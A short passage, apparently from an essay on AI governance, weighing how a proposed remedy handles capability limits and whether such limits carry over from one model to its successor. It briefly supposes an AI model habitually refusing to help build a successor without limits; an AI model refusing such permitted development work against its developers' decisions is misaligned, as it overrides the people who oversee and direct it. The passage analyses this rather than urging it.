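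The remedy has another weakness when applied to capability limits. A gap in a model's knowledge can't pass from one model to the next, because the next developer chooses the training data. A habit of refusing to help build a successor without limits could pass on, but refusals are the easiest limit for holders to remove.
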